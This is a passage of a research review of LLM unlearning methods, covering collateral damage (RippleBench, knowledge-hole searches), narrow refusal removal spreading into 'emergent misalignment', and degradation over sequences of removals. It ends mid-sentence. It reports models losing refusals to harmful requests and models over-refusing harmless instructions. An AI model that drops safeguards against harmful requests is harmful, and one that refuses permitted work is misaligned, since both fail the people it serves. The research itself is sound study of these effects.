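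Rinberg and colleagues checked the ordering by asking paid volunteers which of two articles was closer to a topic. The volunteers agreed with the ranking 85 to 97 per cent of the time when one article was among the nearest ten and the other was distant. They did no better than chance when both were far away, so the ranking is meaningful only as broad bands of distance.

The researchers tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, using models that another group had released. They included GradDiff, RMU, and a version of RMU that also disturbs the model's internal representations during training to make the removal harder to undo. RepNoise makes the representations of harmful text resemble random noise. Representation rerouting (RR) makes them perpendicular to the originals, and PB&J removes the components linked to the target concept. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains the model to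 imitate one that lacks knowledge of the subject. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) prepares the model to withstand later attempts to retrain it.

Every method lowered accuracy most near the removed topics, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance. The recovery was smooth for ELM, but GradDiff and TAR caused steep losses at all distances. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that all eight methods do noticeable damage far from the removed topics. However, they also describe RR and PB&J as staying close to the original model's accuracy there, which suggests that distant damage is avoidable.

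The curves also changed during training. RMU's accuracy fell steadily with each saved version of the model, whereas ELM's dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered. When a developer stops training therefore affects how far the damage spreads. ELM produced nearly identical curves on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B to those on Llama, so the researchers attribute the shape more to the method than to the model. For RMU, the only additional model they list is Zephyr.

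The far end of each curve probably overstates how far damage spreads, because the tested models had unlearned hazardous biology as a whole, while the benchmark measures distance from one topic at a time. An article 900 places from anthrax may be only three places from smallpox. Each question appears at almost eight different distances on average, and the researchers count its loss at all of them. Counting it only at the shortest distance would separate near damage from far damage more cleanly. The researchers mention this alternative but did not use it for the main results.

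For most methods, accuracy was also much lower on the original WMDP questions than on questions about the nearest Wikipedia articles. Rinberg and colleagues take this as evidence that unlearning suppresses particular phrasings but leaves the underlying concept intact. However, RMU, as Li and colleagues designed it, trains the model on research papers, not on the WMDP questions. The nearby questions also test encyclopedia facts, many of which unlearning is supposed to preserve, so a developer would want some gap.

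The uneven answer key may explain another part of the gap. The correct answer is C in 44 per cent of RippleBench questions and A in only 10 per cent, so a badly damaged model that always chose C would score 44 per cent, far above the usual 25. The researchers argue that the imbalance does not affect comparisons with the original model because both models answer the same questions. That holds only if unlearning does not change the model's preference for particular letters.

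### Searching for knowledge holes

RippleBench gives every model the same questions. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) added a search that adapts to the model under test. Their definition of a knowledge hole requires a well-formed question that the model answered well before unlearning and badly after it, and whose answer is not in the forget set.

Their simpler method starts from keywords in the forget set. A language model turns these into harmless questions, so a passage about mixing chemicals for a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. For RMU, they took five keywords from each of 200 biology papers, which gave 1,000 questions. Another language model then discarded invalid questions and any answerable from the papers. Only 105 remained, probably because research papers contain so much ordinary biology.

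The search method trains a question writer, a copy of Llama-2-7B, by reinforcement learning. The writer proposes a question $q$, the unlearned model gives a reply $r$, and a judge model assigns a reward:

$$J(q,r) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } q \text{ is not a valid question} \\ 10 & \text{if } q \text{ is valid and } r \text{ is gibberish} \\ c(q,r) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The score $c(q,r)$ runs from 0 to 9 and is higher for worse replies. The writer earns extra reward for questions that differ from its earlier ones, so that it doesn't keep repeating one successful question. Ko and colleagues kept every question that earned the full 10 points at any time during this training. For RMU, there were 1,627 such questions. The same filtering as before left 359, and removing near-duplicates left 75.

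They tested four methods. RMU removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr. The other three removed harmful answers from Mistral-7B, using 50 examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons. Their retain set was 817 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. One of these three, by Yao and colleagues, combines gradient ascent, training on random replies and ordinary training on the retain set. A judge model rated answers from 1 to 10.

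| Method | MMLU accuracy (%) | Keyword questions, score out of 10 | Given the lowest score (%) | Searched questions, score out of 10 | Given the lowest score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.85 → 4.50 | 45.7 | 7.75 → 1.04 | 98.7 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 53.5 → 51.6 | 7.26 → 2.26 | 75.2 | 6.10 → 1.13 | 89.4 |
| NPO + retain training | 53.5 → 53.6 | 7.26 → 3.66 | 31.7 | 6.22 → 1.19 | 82.3 |
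| Yao and colleagues' method | 53.5 → 51.2 | 7.26 → 3.45 | 38.5 | 5.88 → 1.13 | 89.4 |

The figure of 98.7 per cent (74 of 75 questions) comes from questions on which this same model had already produced gibberish, so it mainly shows that the failures recur when someone asks again. It doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would see one. The original model's score of 7.75 on the same questions is more informative, because it shows that the model answered them well before unlearning.

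The keyword questions better indicate how common the damage is, because Ko and colleagues wrote them without consulting the unlearned model. Almost half of the 105 questions got the lowest score after RMU. But the questions were all based on the forget set, so that rate applies only to topics close to the removed material.

After RMU, the searches found failures mostly within virology, vaccines and related medicine. After the other three methods, the failures extended to cooking, mythology and everyday life. The NPO model answered a question about the best way to catch a butterfly by repeating "1. P", and the gradient ascent model repeated "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. The difference between RMU and the other methods resembles the one between RMU and GradDiff in RippleBench, although the forget sets here also differed.

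Standard tests detected some of the damage. After unlearning with Yao and colleagues' method, accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 79.9 to 69.2 per cent, and the score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, fell from 6.70 to 5.08. A developer would probably notice such differences, though Ko and colleagues call them modest.

Under their definition, a model can have a knowledge hole and still retain the knowledge. Keyword questions are likely to contain forget-tokens, which can trigger a failure on their own. After RMU, fluency on these questions fell from 4.83 to 2.89 out of 5, about as much as accuracy did. A model that had only lost some facts should still write fluent sentences. When asked how virology relates to other sciences, the RMU model produced word fragments, which looks more like the disruption RMU trains into the model than missing knowledge.

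Training on random replies has a different side effect. When Ko and colleagues asked the model treated with Yao and colleagues' method how best to lose weight, it replied, "Ah, the smell of freedom is so sweet, like sugarcane in Cuba". The model had apparently learned to give random replies to harmless questions too. Ko and colleagues neither reworded the questions nor inspected the model internally, so they can't rule out that it had lost the knowledge instead. Their search also rewards gibberish most, so it would tend to miss fluent but false answers.

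Yao and colleagues' method did most of its damage to the keyword questions at the very end of unlearning. After 600 steps, the model still gave harmful answers to 4 per cent of the forget-set prompts and scored 7.01 on the keyword questions. After 740 steps, it gave no harmful answers to those prompts, and its score had fallen to 3.45. Stopping slightly early would have preserved nearly all of the nearby knowledge, but some holes would have remained, since the search still found questions with an average score of 1.27 at step 600.

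The damage also varies from run to run. In a check with three random seeds, this time updating all of the model's weights, the average score on the keyword questions fell from 7.33 to 5.24, with a standard deviation of about 2. Two developers using the same method and data could therefore get very different amounts of damage.

### Attempts to repair the holes

Ko and colleagues tried two ways of repairing the model treated with Yao and colleagues' method, both of which trained it on the questions it now got wrong. Ordinary training on good answers raised the score on the keyword questions from 3.45 to 7.49. However, harmful answers returned on 10 per cent of the forget-set prompts, and a new search found further questions, 65.5 per cent of which received the lowest score. Training the model to match the original model's predictions restored the keyword questions almost as well, and only 15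 per cent of the questions found by a new search received the lowest score. But harmful answers returned on 90 per cent of the forget-set prompts, so this training had largely undone the unlearning.

The researchers also tried putting the holes into the retain set. The new retain set consisted of 600 searched questions, 100 keyword questions and 117 of the original TruthfulQA questions. They then unlearned again, searched the new model for holes and updated the retain set, running this cycle three times in all.

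| Round | Keyword questions, score out of 10 | Given the lowest score (%) | Newly searched questions, score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 3.45 | 38.5 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 6.15 | 8.1 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 65.2 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 4.66 | 27.6 | 1.09 |

Ko and colleagues describe an "onion effect", in which each repair uncovers new holes. The last column fits this description, but it would look much the same for any model in which the search can find failures. Their clearest evidence of limited repair comes from the 600 searched questions in the retain set. After the first round, these had improved only from 1.11 to 2.25, even though the model had trained on them.

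The keyword scores are harder to interpret. In round 2, the average over all 161 keyword questions was 2.45. The retain set contained 100 of these questions, which could have averaged at most 3.33, even if the other 61 had all received the lowest possible score. Those 100 had averaged 3.41 before any repair, so the second round left the model worse on questions it had just trained on. New damage elsewhere cannot explain that drop. Chance could account for much of the pattern, since the table gives only one score per round and the rounds differ by about as much as the seeds did in the other check.

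Ko and colleagues don't state whether each round starts from the original model or from the last unlearned one. They do report training each round until harmful answers reach zero, which makes sense only if the starting model still gives harmful answers. This suggests that each round starts from the original model. If so, damage does not build up from round to round, and the swings are not evidence of what happens to a model over many removal requests.

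### Removing refusals in one area

Unlearning can have side effects on a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) applied unlearning to refusals. They reasoned that a developer may want to remove refusals on only one subject, because a refusal that is right in one setting can be wrong in another, such as when a medical chatbot refuses medical questions.

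They used a model's own refusals to requests about cybersecurity as the forget set and suppressed them with NPO. They then did the same for a category they call safety, with prompts from several public collections of harmful requests. The basic version had no retain term. Instead, they selected a version of the model whose MMLU accuracy, measured on five subjects, had fallen by less than 3 per cent. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B in seven areas.

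| Refusals (%) | Original | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Safety refusals removed, with retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
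| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

In Mistral, removing cybersecurity refusals also weakened safety refusals but left most other areas unchanged. Removing safety refusals had much wider effects, and cybersecurity refusals ended up rarer than the safety refusals the researchers had targeted. Qwen2.5-7B followed a similar pattern, with the removal of safety refusals reducing cybersecurity refusals from 93 to 13 per cent and bias refusals from 100 to 62 per cent. MMLU accuracy fell by about one point in Mistral and hardly at all in Qwen, so a knowledge test would not have revealed the change.

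One side effect was probably welcome. Removing safety refusals from the original Qwen model reduced its refusals from about half to about a tenth of the prompts in a test for excessive caution, which includes many harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Removing refusals on one subject may weaken refusals on others partly because models refuse in similar words whatever the subject. Suppressing "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" for one kind of request could then suppress it for all. Similar wording can't be the full explanation, because removing cybersecurity refusals left Mistral's refusals on bias and toxicity almost unchanged.

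Mushtaq and colleagues looked for the difference in the original model's internal representations. At layer 5 of Mistral, they compared the main direction of variation among prompts from each area with the representations of prompts from the other areas. The cybersecurity direction overlapped mainly with the safety prompts, while the safety direction overlapped with every other area. This matched the spread of the damage. Measuring the overlap is a promising way to predict which topics a removal will harm, but two interventions are too few to establish how well it works.

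Adding examples of refusals from the other areas to a retain set restored those refusals unevenly. In Mistral, cybersecurity refusals recovered completely, but bias refusals returned only to 56.5 per cent. Safety refusals also rose from 36.6 to 40.9 per cent, which slightly weakened the intended effect.

Shared representations should also affect whether damage spreads between languages. Multilingual models tend to represent a sentence and its translation similarly in their middle layers, so a change there would probably affect both. But *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* found changes mostly in the last third of the layers, which deal more with the wording of a particular language. Unlearning in English might therefore leave both the target knowledge and related harmless knowledge easier to access in Korean, for example, than in English. This is an inference from where the changes occurred,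 and a developer would have to test each language to confirm it.

### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread of compliance "emergent misalignment". Betley and colleagues introduced the term in 2025, after models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code began to give malicious replies to harmless, unrelated questions. If narrow training can change a model's general character, narrow unlearning might too.

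Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give some reason for caution in *An Emergent Mirage*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and ran a second series in the opposite order. At regular intervals, they sampled 50 replies to each of eight harmless questions and had a judge model rate the replies. They counted a reply as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

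They reproduced the basic effect and found that about 40 examples of safe advice were enough to reverse it. The repaired model then stayed aligned through another round of risky advice, but this resistance depended on the safe answers being considerably longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

Rao and colleagues studied fine-tuning in a single model, so their results do not directly contradict those on unlearning. The two groups also measured different things. Rao and colleagues saw no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests, whereas harmful requests make up much of Mushtaq and colleagues' evidence. Mushtaq and colleagues measured a fall in refusals outside the target area, which does not show that the model had become malicious towards ordinary users. Refusals tend to be short, so a control for length would be useful in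 refusal unlearning too.

### Side behaviours that depend on the target direction

Dang and colleagues, whose variant of RMU shifted a model's judgement of film reviews, tried it on a much wider range of behaviours. To find a direction for a concept, they collected two sets of prompts that differ in that concept and trained a simple classifier to separate the model's representations of them. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give the concept vector $\boldsymbol{\lambda}_W$. During unlearning, each hazardous text's representation then moves towards

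$$\mathbf{z}^f_{\text{ref}} + c\,\boldsymbol{\lambda}_W$$

where $\mathbf{z}^f_{\text{ref}}$ is the original representation and $c$ sets the strength. The retain term is the same as in RMU. If its protection were complete, the choice of $\boldsymbol{\lambda}_W$ would matter only for hazardous texts.

It matters for other texts too. With a direction associated with refusal, Llama-3-8B went from refusing 3.8 per cent of harmless instructions to refusing all of them. With a random direction, it refused 4.8 per cent. The refusal direction also lowered WMDP accuracy from 58.7 to 31.8 per cent and left MMLU at 62.5, compared with 63.8 before unlearning. On the usual pair of tests, this looks like a successful removal, yet the model had become useless as an assistant. (The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the exact rate may be slightly off.)

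Dang and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the model to remove the component of hazardous representations that lies along the refusal direction. Llama's refusals of harmful instructions fell from 98.1 to 1.9 per cent. The unlearning was weaker in this case, with WMDP accuracy at 38.4 per cent, and MMLU accuracy fell to 55.1 per cent. A developer who chose such a target carelessly could remove some of a model's dangerous knowledge and, in the same run, most of its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

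Some of the side behaviours are improvements. A direction linked to truthfulness raised Zephyr's accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA from 39.0 to 44.9 per cent, and ablating that direction lowered it to 26.1. Another direction came from comparing prompts that ask for a country's capital with prompts that give only the country's name. After unlearning with it, Zephyr supplied the capital without instructions 69.0 per cent of the time, up from 24.6. With a direction for naming the language a person speaks, however, the score for capitals fell from 24.6 to 0.7 per cent, presumably because the model now treated a bare name as a request for a language. This drop is an exception to the researchers' report that unrelated tasks were unaffected.

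Adding the same vectors while the model runs, without training, also produced the behaviours. But it did not remove hazardous knowledge selectively, since WMDP and MMLU accuracy either both stayed the same or both fell. The side behaviours therefore come from the direction itself, and unlearning makes them permanent by changing the weights.

Dang and colleagues also calculate how rarely a random direction lines up with a concept. For a random unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ in $d$ dimensions, they prove that

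$$P\left(|\langle \mathbf{u}, \boldsymbol{\lambda}_W \rangle| \leq \epsilon\right) \geq 1 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

The inner product measures how closely the two directions agree, from 0 if they are perpendicular to 1 if they are identical. Zephyr's representations have 4,096 dimensions, so the chance that the inner product exceeds 0.1 for any given concept is less than one in 300 million.

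The proof assumes that every direction is equally likely, which is not true of RMU as Li and colleagues defined it. They draw each component of the vector from between 0 and 1, so all are positive, and two independent draws have an average inner product of about 0.75 after scaling to unit length. The vector could still be nearly perpendicular to most concepts, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Developers who draw a new vector for each removal would also push different topics in much the same direction.

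Even a truly random direction can have side effects, although they are harder to predict. Unlearning with one lowered Zephyr's score for naming capitals from 24.6 to 11.2 per cent. In Mistral-7B, the share of positive film reviews labelled correctly dropped from 89.8 to 6.1 per cent, because 93.2 per cent of the model's replies were neither "positive" nor "negative". A Mistral model unlearned with a random direction gave such replies to only 0.5 per cent of negative reviews. The two Mistral models scored 51.3 and 55.9 per cent on MMLU, so they came from different runs, and the settings of the run may matter more here than the direction.

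## What happens to a model over a series of removals

Suppose each removal costs a model 3 per cent of whatever utility it still has. If $U_0$ is the original utility and $r$ the share lost each time, the utility after $k$ removals is

$$U_k = U_0\,(1-r)^k$$

With $r = 0.03$, about 54 per cent remains after 20 removals and 5 per cent after 100. No removal in this calculation makes any other one worse, so a steep decline over a long sequence is not in itself evidence of cascading degradation.

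The calculation does give a baseline for reading measured curves. If every removal takes the same share, each one costs fewer points than the last: 3 at the start and about 1.7 by the twentieth. A curve that steepens is losing more than the baseline predicts, as cascading degradation would make it do. (It may also steepen because the later requests are harder.)

### The first sequence experiments

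*On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early result close to the 3 per cent example. The researchers had Llama-2-7B forget ten of TOFU's fictional authors in five requests of two authors each. The table gives accuracy for SOPO, a method that trains the model to refuse forget-set questions and uses a more complex optimiser than usual.

| After request | Authors to forget (%) | Other invented authors (%) | Real authors (%) | World facts (%) |
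|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | about 90 | 85.8 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 84.2 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| 2 | 36.8 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 82.5 |
| 3 | 38.8 | 80.9 | 82.0 | 81.3 |
| 4 | 47.0 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| 5 | 56.6 | 75.2 | 76.8 | 76.5 |

Scores for retained knowledge fell by an average of 2.4 to 2.9 per cent per request, and the decline did not clearly speed up. The removals also became less and less effective, since accuracy on the authors the model was meant to forget more than doubled.

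The number of requests seems to matter more than the amount removed. In another run, SOPO handled three requests covering 2, 10 and 20 authors. The model ended with 80.2 per cent on the other invented authors and 84.2 per cent on world facts, so this run did less harm than the five-request run despite removing at least twice as many authors. A third run had ten requests of two authors each and finished at 76.7 and 75.4 per cent, about the same as the five-request run. At a constant rate of loss, accuracy on the other invented authors would have dropped to about 66 per cent, so the decline had levelled off, possibly because the later removals were achieving so little.

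Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, saw a more extreme version with NPO, also using TOFU and a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. With a retain term, NPO kept utility acceptable after a single removal of 10 or 20 authors. When they removed two authors at a time over ten requests, utility fell to zero within a few requests, even though they had removed fewer authors by then. They attribute this to NPO's reference model, which changes after every removal. For six of the seven existing methods they tested, utility came close to zero at some point in the sequence. The exception trained the model to reply with some form of "I don't know".

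A model with a utility score close to zero may still have most of its abilities, because the score is a harmonic mean of several measures and falls to near zero when any one of them does. Yuan and colleagues removed knowledge of 20 real people from Llama-3-8B in a single removal. After the "I don't know" training, the model scored exactly zero for utility on similar people it should have remembered, but its MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.8 to 62.5 per cent.

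Test design can also cause some of the decline. In the sequence that covered the most authors, Yuan and colleagues removed 20 at a time until 90 per cent were gone, and used only the remaining authors as the retain set. One of their own methods held up until the last few removals, then also fell to nearly zero, mainly because of lower scores on general knowledge. When they added unrelated instructions to keep the retain set at 2,000 examples or more, most of this decline disappeared. It had come from a shortage of retain data, which a real developer could avoid.

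Gao and colleagues report much larger losses when a model unlearns school subjects than when it unlearns invented authors. They had Llama-2-7B unlearn questions on biology, physics, chemistry and economics in turn. Two methods sharply damaged general question answering at the first request. SOPO and PO, a simpler relative, caused damage more slowly. Both here train the model on randomly chosen answers. By the fourth request, accuracy with SOPO and PO had fallen by 20 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and by 30 per cent on OpenbookQA, a test of elementary science.

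Those two figures are hard to reconcile with a table in the same paper, which gives PO 75.8 per cent on CommonsenseQA and 77.6 per cent on OpenbookQA after the same four subjects were removed. These scores are only about three points below those of Gao and colleagues' own method, which they describe as nearly equal to the original model. The discrepancy becomes large as losses compound. If the model kept losing accuracy at the same rate, after 20 requests it would retain about 33 per cent of its CommonsenseQA accuracy at the larger loss and about 84 per cent at the loss implied by the table.

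The *MUSE* benchmark used far bigger requests. Lee and colleagues removed four successive portions of BBC news from Llama-2-7B, each about 800,000 tokens long, and found that utility tended to fall substantially as the requests accumulated. Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO left no utility after the first portion, so later removals could not reduce it further. With a retain term, removing the first portion lowered the utility score by 18 to 51 per cent. Four removals at the lower rate would leave only 46 per cent of the original score, even if they did not interact. Utility also fell when the researchers enlarged a single forget set to 3.3 million tokens, the combined size of the four portions, so some of the decline would probably have occurred in one large removal too.

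### Hundreds of small requests

Most of the 2024 experiments tested sequences of ten or fewer unlearning requests. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 300, using 600 texts invented by GPT-4o. The texts imitate personal information, copyrighted works and harmful content, although the harmful texts are things like rumours and contain no hazardous knowledge. Some of the 600 texts were needed for the retain set, so the average request covered fewer than two. Requests in *MUSE* are far larger, so counts of requests from different studies can't be compared directly.

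A single removal by gradient ascent had little effect on Llama-3-8B. In a sequence of 100 removals, accuracy on both the forget set and the retain set had dropped sharply by the 25th.

The next table covers all 300 requests. Its utility score compares the unlearned model's performance on the retained texts with that of a model trained only on those texts. A score of 1 means the two models perform equally well, and the score falls as the gap widens in either direction.

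| Model and method | 60 requests | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 | MMLU after 300 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, GradDiff | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO + KL | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 45.3 |
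| Qwen3-14B, GradDiff | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, NPO + KL | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 76.5 |

The comparison models scored 66.0 per cent (Llama) and 80.0 per cent (Qwen) on MMLU.

Hardly any of these curves follow the baseline. Qwen under gradient ascent retained 0.68 after 60 requests. A constant rate of loss would have left 0.46 after 120, but the score was 0.27, and it reached zero by 180. When the same model was trained under NPO with a KL retain term, most of the loss came in the first 60 requests. At that rate it would have finished at about 0.22, but it finished at 0.60.

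GradDiff's score in Llama rose instead, from almost nothing after 60 requests to nearly half after 300. Each request also trains the model on retained texts, so later requests may have restored some of what the early ones destroyed. That can't be the full explanation, because GradDiff's score in Qwen roughly halved over the same sequence.

The newer results agree with the older ones that gradient ascent quickly ruins a model unless something restrains it. They are more favourable to NPO with a retain term: the model collapsed within a few requests in Yuan and colleagues' experiment but kept a utility score of 0.60 through 300 requests in the newer one. The experiments used different models, texts, request sizes and utility scores, and it isn't clear which of these differences explains the disagreement.

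The MMLU results are also much better than those in the other columns. After plain NPO, Llama had almost no utility left on the retained texts but had lost only about eight points on MMLU. It had learned the retained texts, which were invented, in a short round of fine-tuning, and such knowledge may be easier to disturb than facts that appeared many times in its original training. But MMLU scores can understate the damage to other abilities. A version of Xu and colleagues' own method with one component removed ended at 62.4 per cent on MMLU but only 14.1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems on which the comparison model scored 58.8 per cent.

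A low score after many requests doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, since brief further training brought Yi-6B's score back up after 100 removals at a low learning rate.

### Gradual loss and sudden collapse

Several of the longest sequences come from models that handle images as well as text. In *ICU-Bench*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained two such models, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, on invented medical reports and employment contracts, then carried out 100 removals of seven people each. They checked for wider damage with VQAv2, a general test of questions about pictures.

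The last column below is a projection from the baseline, assuming that the second 50 removals reduce accuracy by the same proportion as the first 50. MMUnlearner is a method designed for models of this kind, and MANU switches off neurons associated with the material to be forgotten.

| VQAv2 accuracy (%) | Original | After 20 | After 50 | After 100 | Projected for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, gradient ascent + KL | 76.8 | 71.4 | 70.3 | 68.5 | 64 |
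| Qwen2-VL, MMUnlearner | 76.8 | 76.7 | 74.3 | 68.0 | 72 |
| Qwen2-VL, MANU | 76.8 | 64.4 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 1 |
| LLaVA, GradDiff | 69.3 | 65.8 | 64.5 | 63.6 | 60 |
| LLaVA, MMUnlearner | 69.3 | 58.8 | 53.4 | 12.1 | 41 |
| LLaVA, MANU | 69.3 | 62.0 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 4 |

MMUnlearner's results for LLaVA are the clearest departure from steady compounding. Accuracy fell by 16 points over the first 50 removals and by 41 over the next 50. In Qwen2-VL, the same method did little damage over the whole sequence. MANU failed in both models at some point between the 20th and 50th removals, after accuracy had barely changed. LLaVA's accuracy after 20 removals was 62.0 per cent, slightly higher than after the first, so a developer who tested it then would have had no warning of the failure.

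Research on model editing had already found this pattern. Editing changes individual facts in a trained model, such as who holds a political office. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, in which repeated edits degraded models slowly at first and then abruptly. Unlike gradient ascent, which pushes a probability down without limit, an edit trains the model towards a definite new answer. Sudden collapse after many small changes may therefore have causes other than runaway gradient ascent.

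### Removed knowledge that comes back

A sequence can also undo its own earlier work. To measure this, Wang and colleagues tested their models after every ten removals on questions about everyone removed so far, with the relevant details masked in the images. If $A_b$ is the accuracy at checkpoint $b$, the rebound is

$$\text{FR}_b = \max(0,\; A_b - A_{b-1})$$

The average rebound for MMUnlearner rose from 1.95 percentage points over the first 50 removals to 5.45 over all 100. For gradient ascent with a KL retain term, it rose from 0.87 to 2.61. GradDiff and MANU had much smaller averages, 0.28 and 0.34.

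This measure exaggerates the return of knowledge in two ways. It counts every rise and ignores every fall, so accuracy that merely fluctuates produces a positive score. The set of removed people also grows by 70 at each checkpoint. If the model forgot the newest 70 less thoroughly than the others, average accuracy rises even though no knowledge has returned.

The first removal provides more convincing evidence, which the researchers gathered by testing it on the same questions throughout the sequence. Under MMUnlearner and under gradient ascent with a KL term, accuracy on those questions fell and later partly recovered, even though none of the later removals was meant to restore anything.

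A low rebound is a good result only if the model still works. Over the 100 removals, MANU's models averaged 0.45 out of 2 for fluency on forget-set questions, compared with 1.80 for MMUnlearner. If a model produces mostly broken text, any knowledge it retains is unlikely to show up in its answers.

Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) report an apparent reversal in *MLUBench*. They removed real entities, including films, buildings and animals, in four successive groups from the image-capable models LLaVA-1.6 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL (4 billion). When they used gradient ascent on the 7-billion-parameter model, the forgetting score for the first group fell from 0.38 to 0.01 by the end of the sequence.

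But the fall in the forgetting score doesn't show that any removed knowledge returned, because only good refusals earn points. A made-up answer scores zero, just as the true answer does, and gibberish doesn't count as a refusal either. Over the same four removals, the model's accuracy on harmless questions from the first group fell from 0.12 to 0.01, which suggests that it could no longer answer anything properly. In an example with GradDiff, the model coherently avoided a question about a film's director after one removal but produced repetitive nonsense after three.

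The researchers had kept only questions that both LLaVA models answered correctly, so the 7-billion-parameter model should have started near 1. Its score of 0.12 therefore means that the first removal did almost all of the damage, and later removals could add little.

Li and colleagues argue that multimodal models have a weakness that text-only models lack, because their internal representations of images and words have to stay matched. In a separate test, performance declined severely whether unlearning changed only the language part or only the vision part. If Li and colleagues are right, a text-only model may not collapse as badly as the models in *MLUBench* and *ICU-Bench* did.

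### Refusals that spread

All of these experiments measure lost accuracy, and most can't distinguish lost knowledge from a new association. *MLUBench* contains one partial exception, in which Li and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to refuse questions about each group in turn. The scores below are for the first group, which later removals did not target.

| After removing group | Refusal of questions to forget | Accuracy on questions to keep |
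|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.27 |

The model refused more and more of the questions it was meant to refuse, even after training had moved on to other subjects. It also refused harmless questions more often. Accuracy on the harmless questions fell by 12 per cent at the second removal, 18 at the third and 27 at the fourth, so the loss was accelerating.

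Refusing harmless questions is a new behaviour that grows over the sequence of removals, and it is unwarranted because the questions had good answers. It is less specific than nonsense triggered by a forget-token. The model may have learned to refuse anything that resembles the training questions, or just to refuse more often. The accuracy score doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers, so it can't show how much of the decline came from refusals.

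None of these sequence experiments tested the model on the same harmless question with and without a suspect word after each removal, so they can't show whether more trigger words appear as removals accumulate or whether old triggers become stronger.

### Hazardous knowledge

Most of the sequences removed invented people or texts, news, or school subjects, in models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues ran the only sequence that removed hazardous knowledge. They trained Llama-2-7B to unlearn WMDP's biosecurity questions and then its chemical security questions. Accuracy on retained questions rose at the second removal, from 55.0 to 55.9 per cent with PO and from 52.5 to 57.2 per cent with SOPO. They don't report the original model's score, so the effect of the first removal on accuracy is unknown.

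They also removed toxic answers from the same model in three requests. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA rose slightly between the first request and the last, from 25.2 to 25.4 per cent with PO and from 25.4 to 26.4 per cent with SOPO. Methods that lose 1 or 2 per cent at each request would show little damage over sequences this short, even if they would eventually ruin the model over a long one.

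## Why a later removal can do more harm than the same removal alone

One removal can affect another before anyone has requested the second. A model that has just unlearned one novelist's biography probably also gives lower probabilities to facts about other novelists, including some that a later request will name. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, argue that the later removal then goes too far, because it applies the full procedure to material the model has already half forgotten. That overshoot is their explanation for cascading degradation. (The paper appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025. The preprint followed only in November 2026, after other papers had already cited it.)

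### Overshooting a half-forgotten target

Gradient ascent lowers an answer's score by $\eta(1-p)$ at each step, so the steps get larger as the answer's probability $p$ falls. Suppose the probability depends on a single score $z$ through the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the learning rate $\eta$ is 1. From a probability of 0.95, five steps lower the score by 0.28 and the probability to 0.94. If an earlier removal has already lowered the probability to 0.50, the same five steps lower the score by 3.68 and the probability to 0.02. A number of steps that was just enough for the original model would therefore be far too many after the earlier removal.

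Other methods can overshoot too. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, giving weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, and then subtracts the change:

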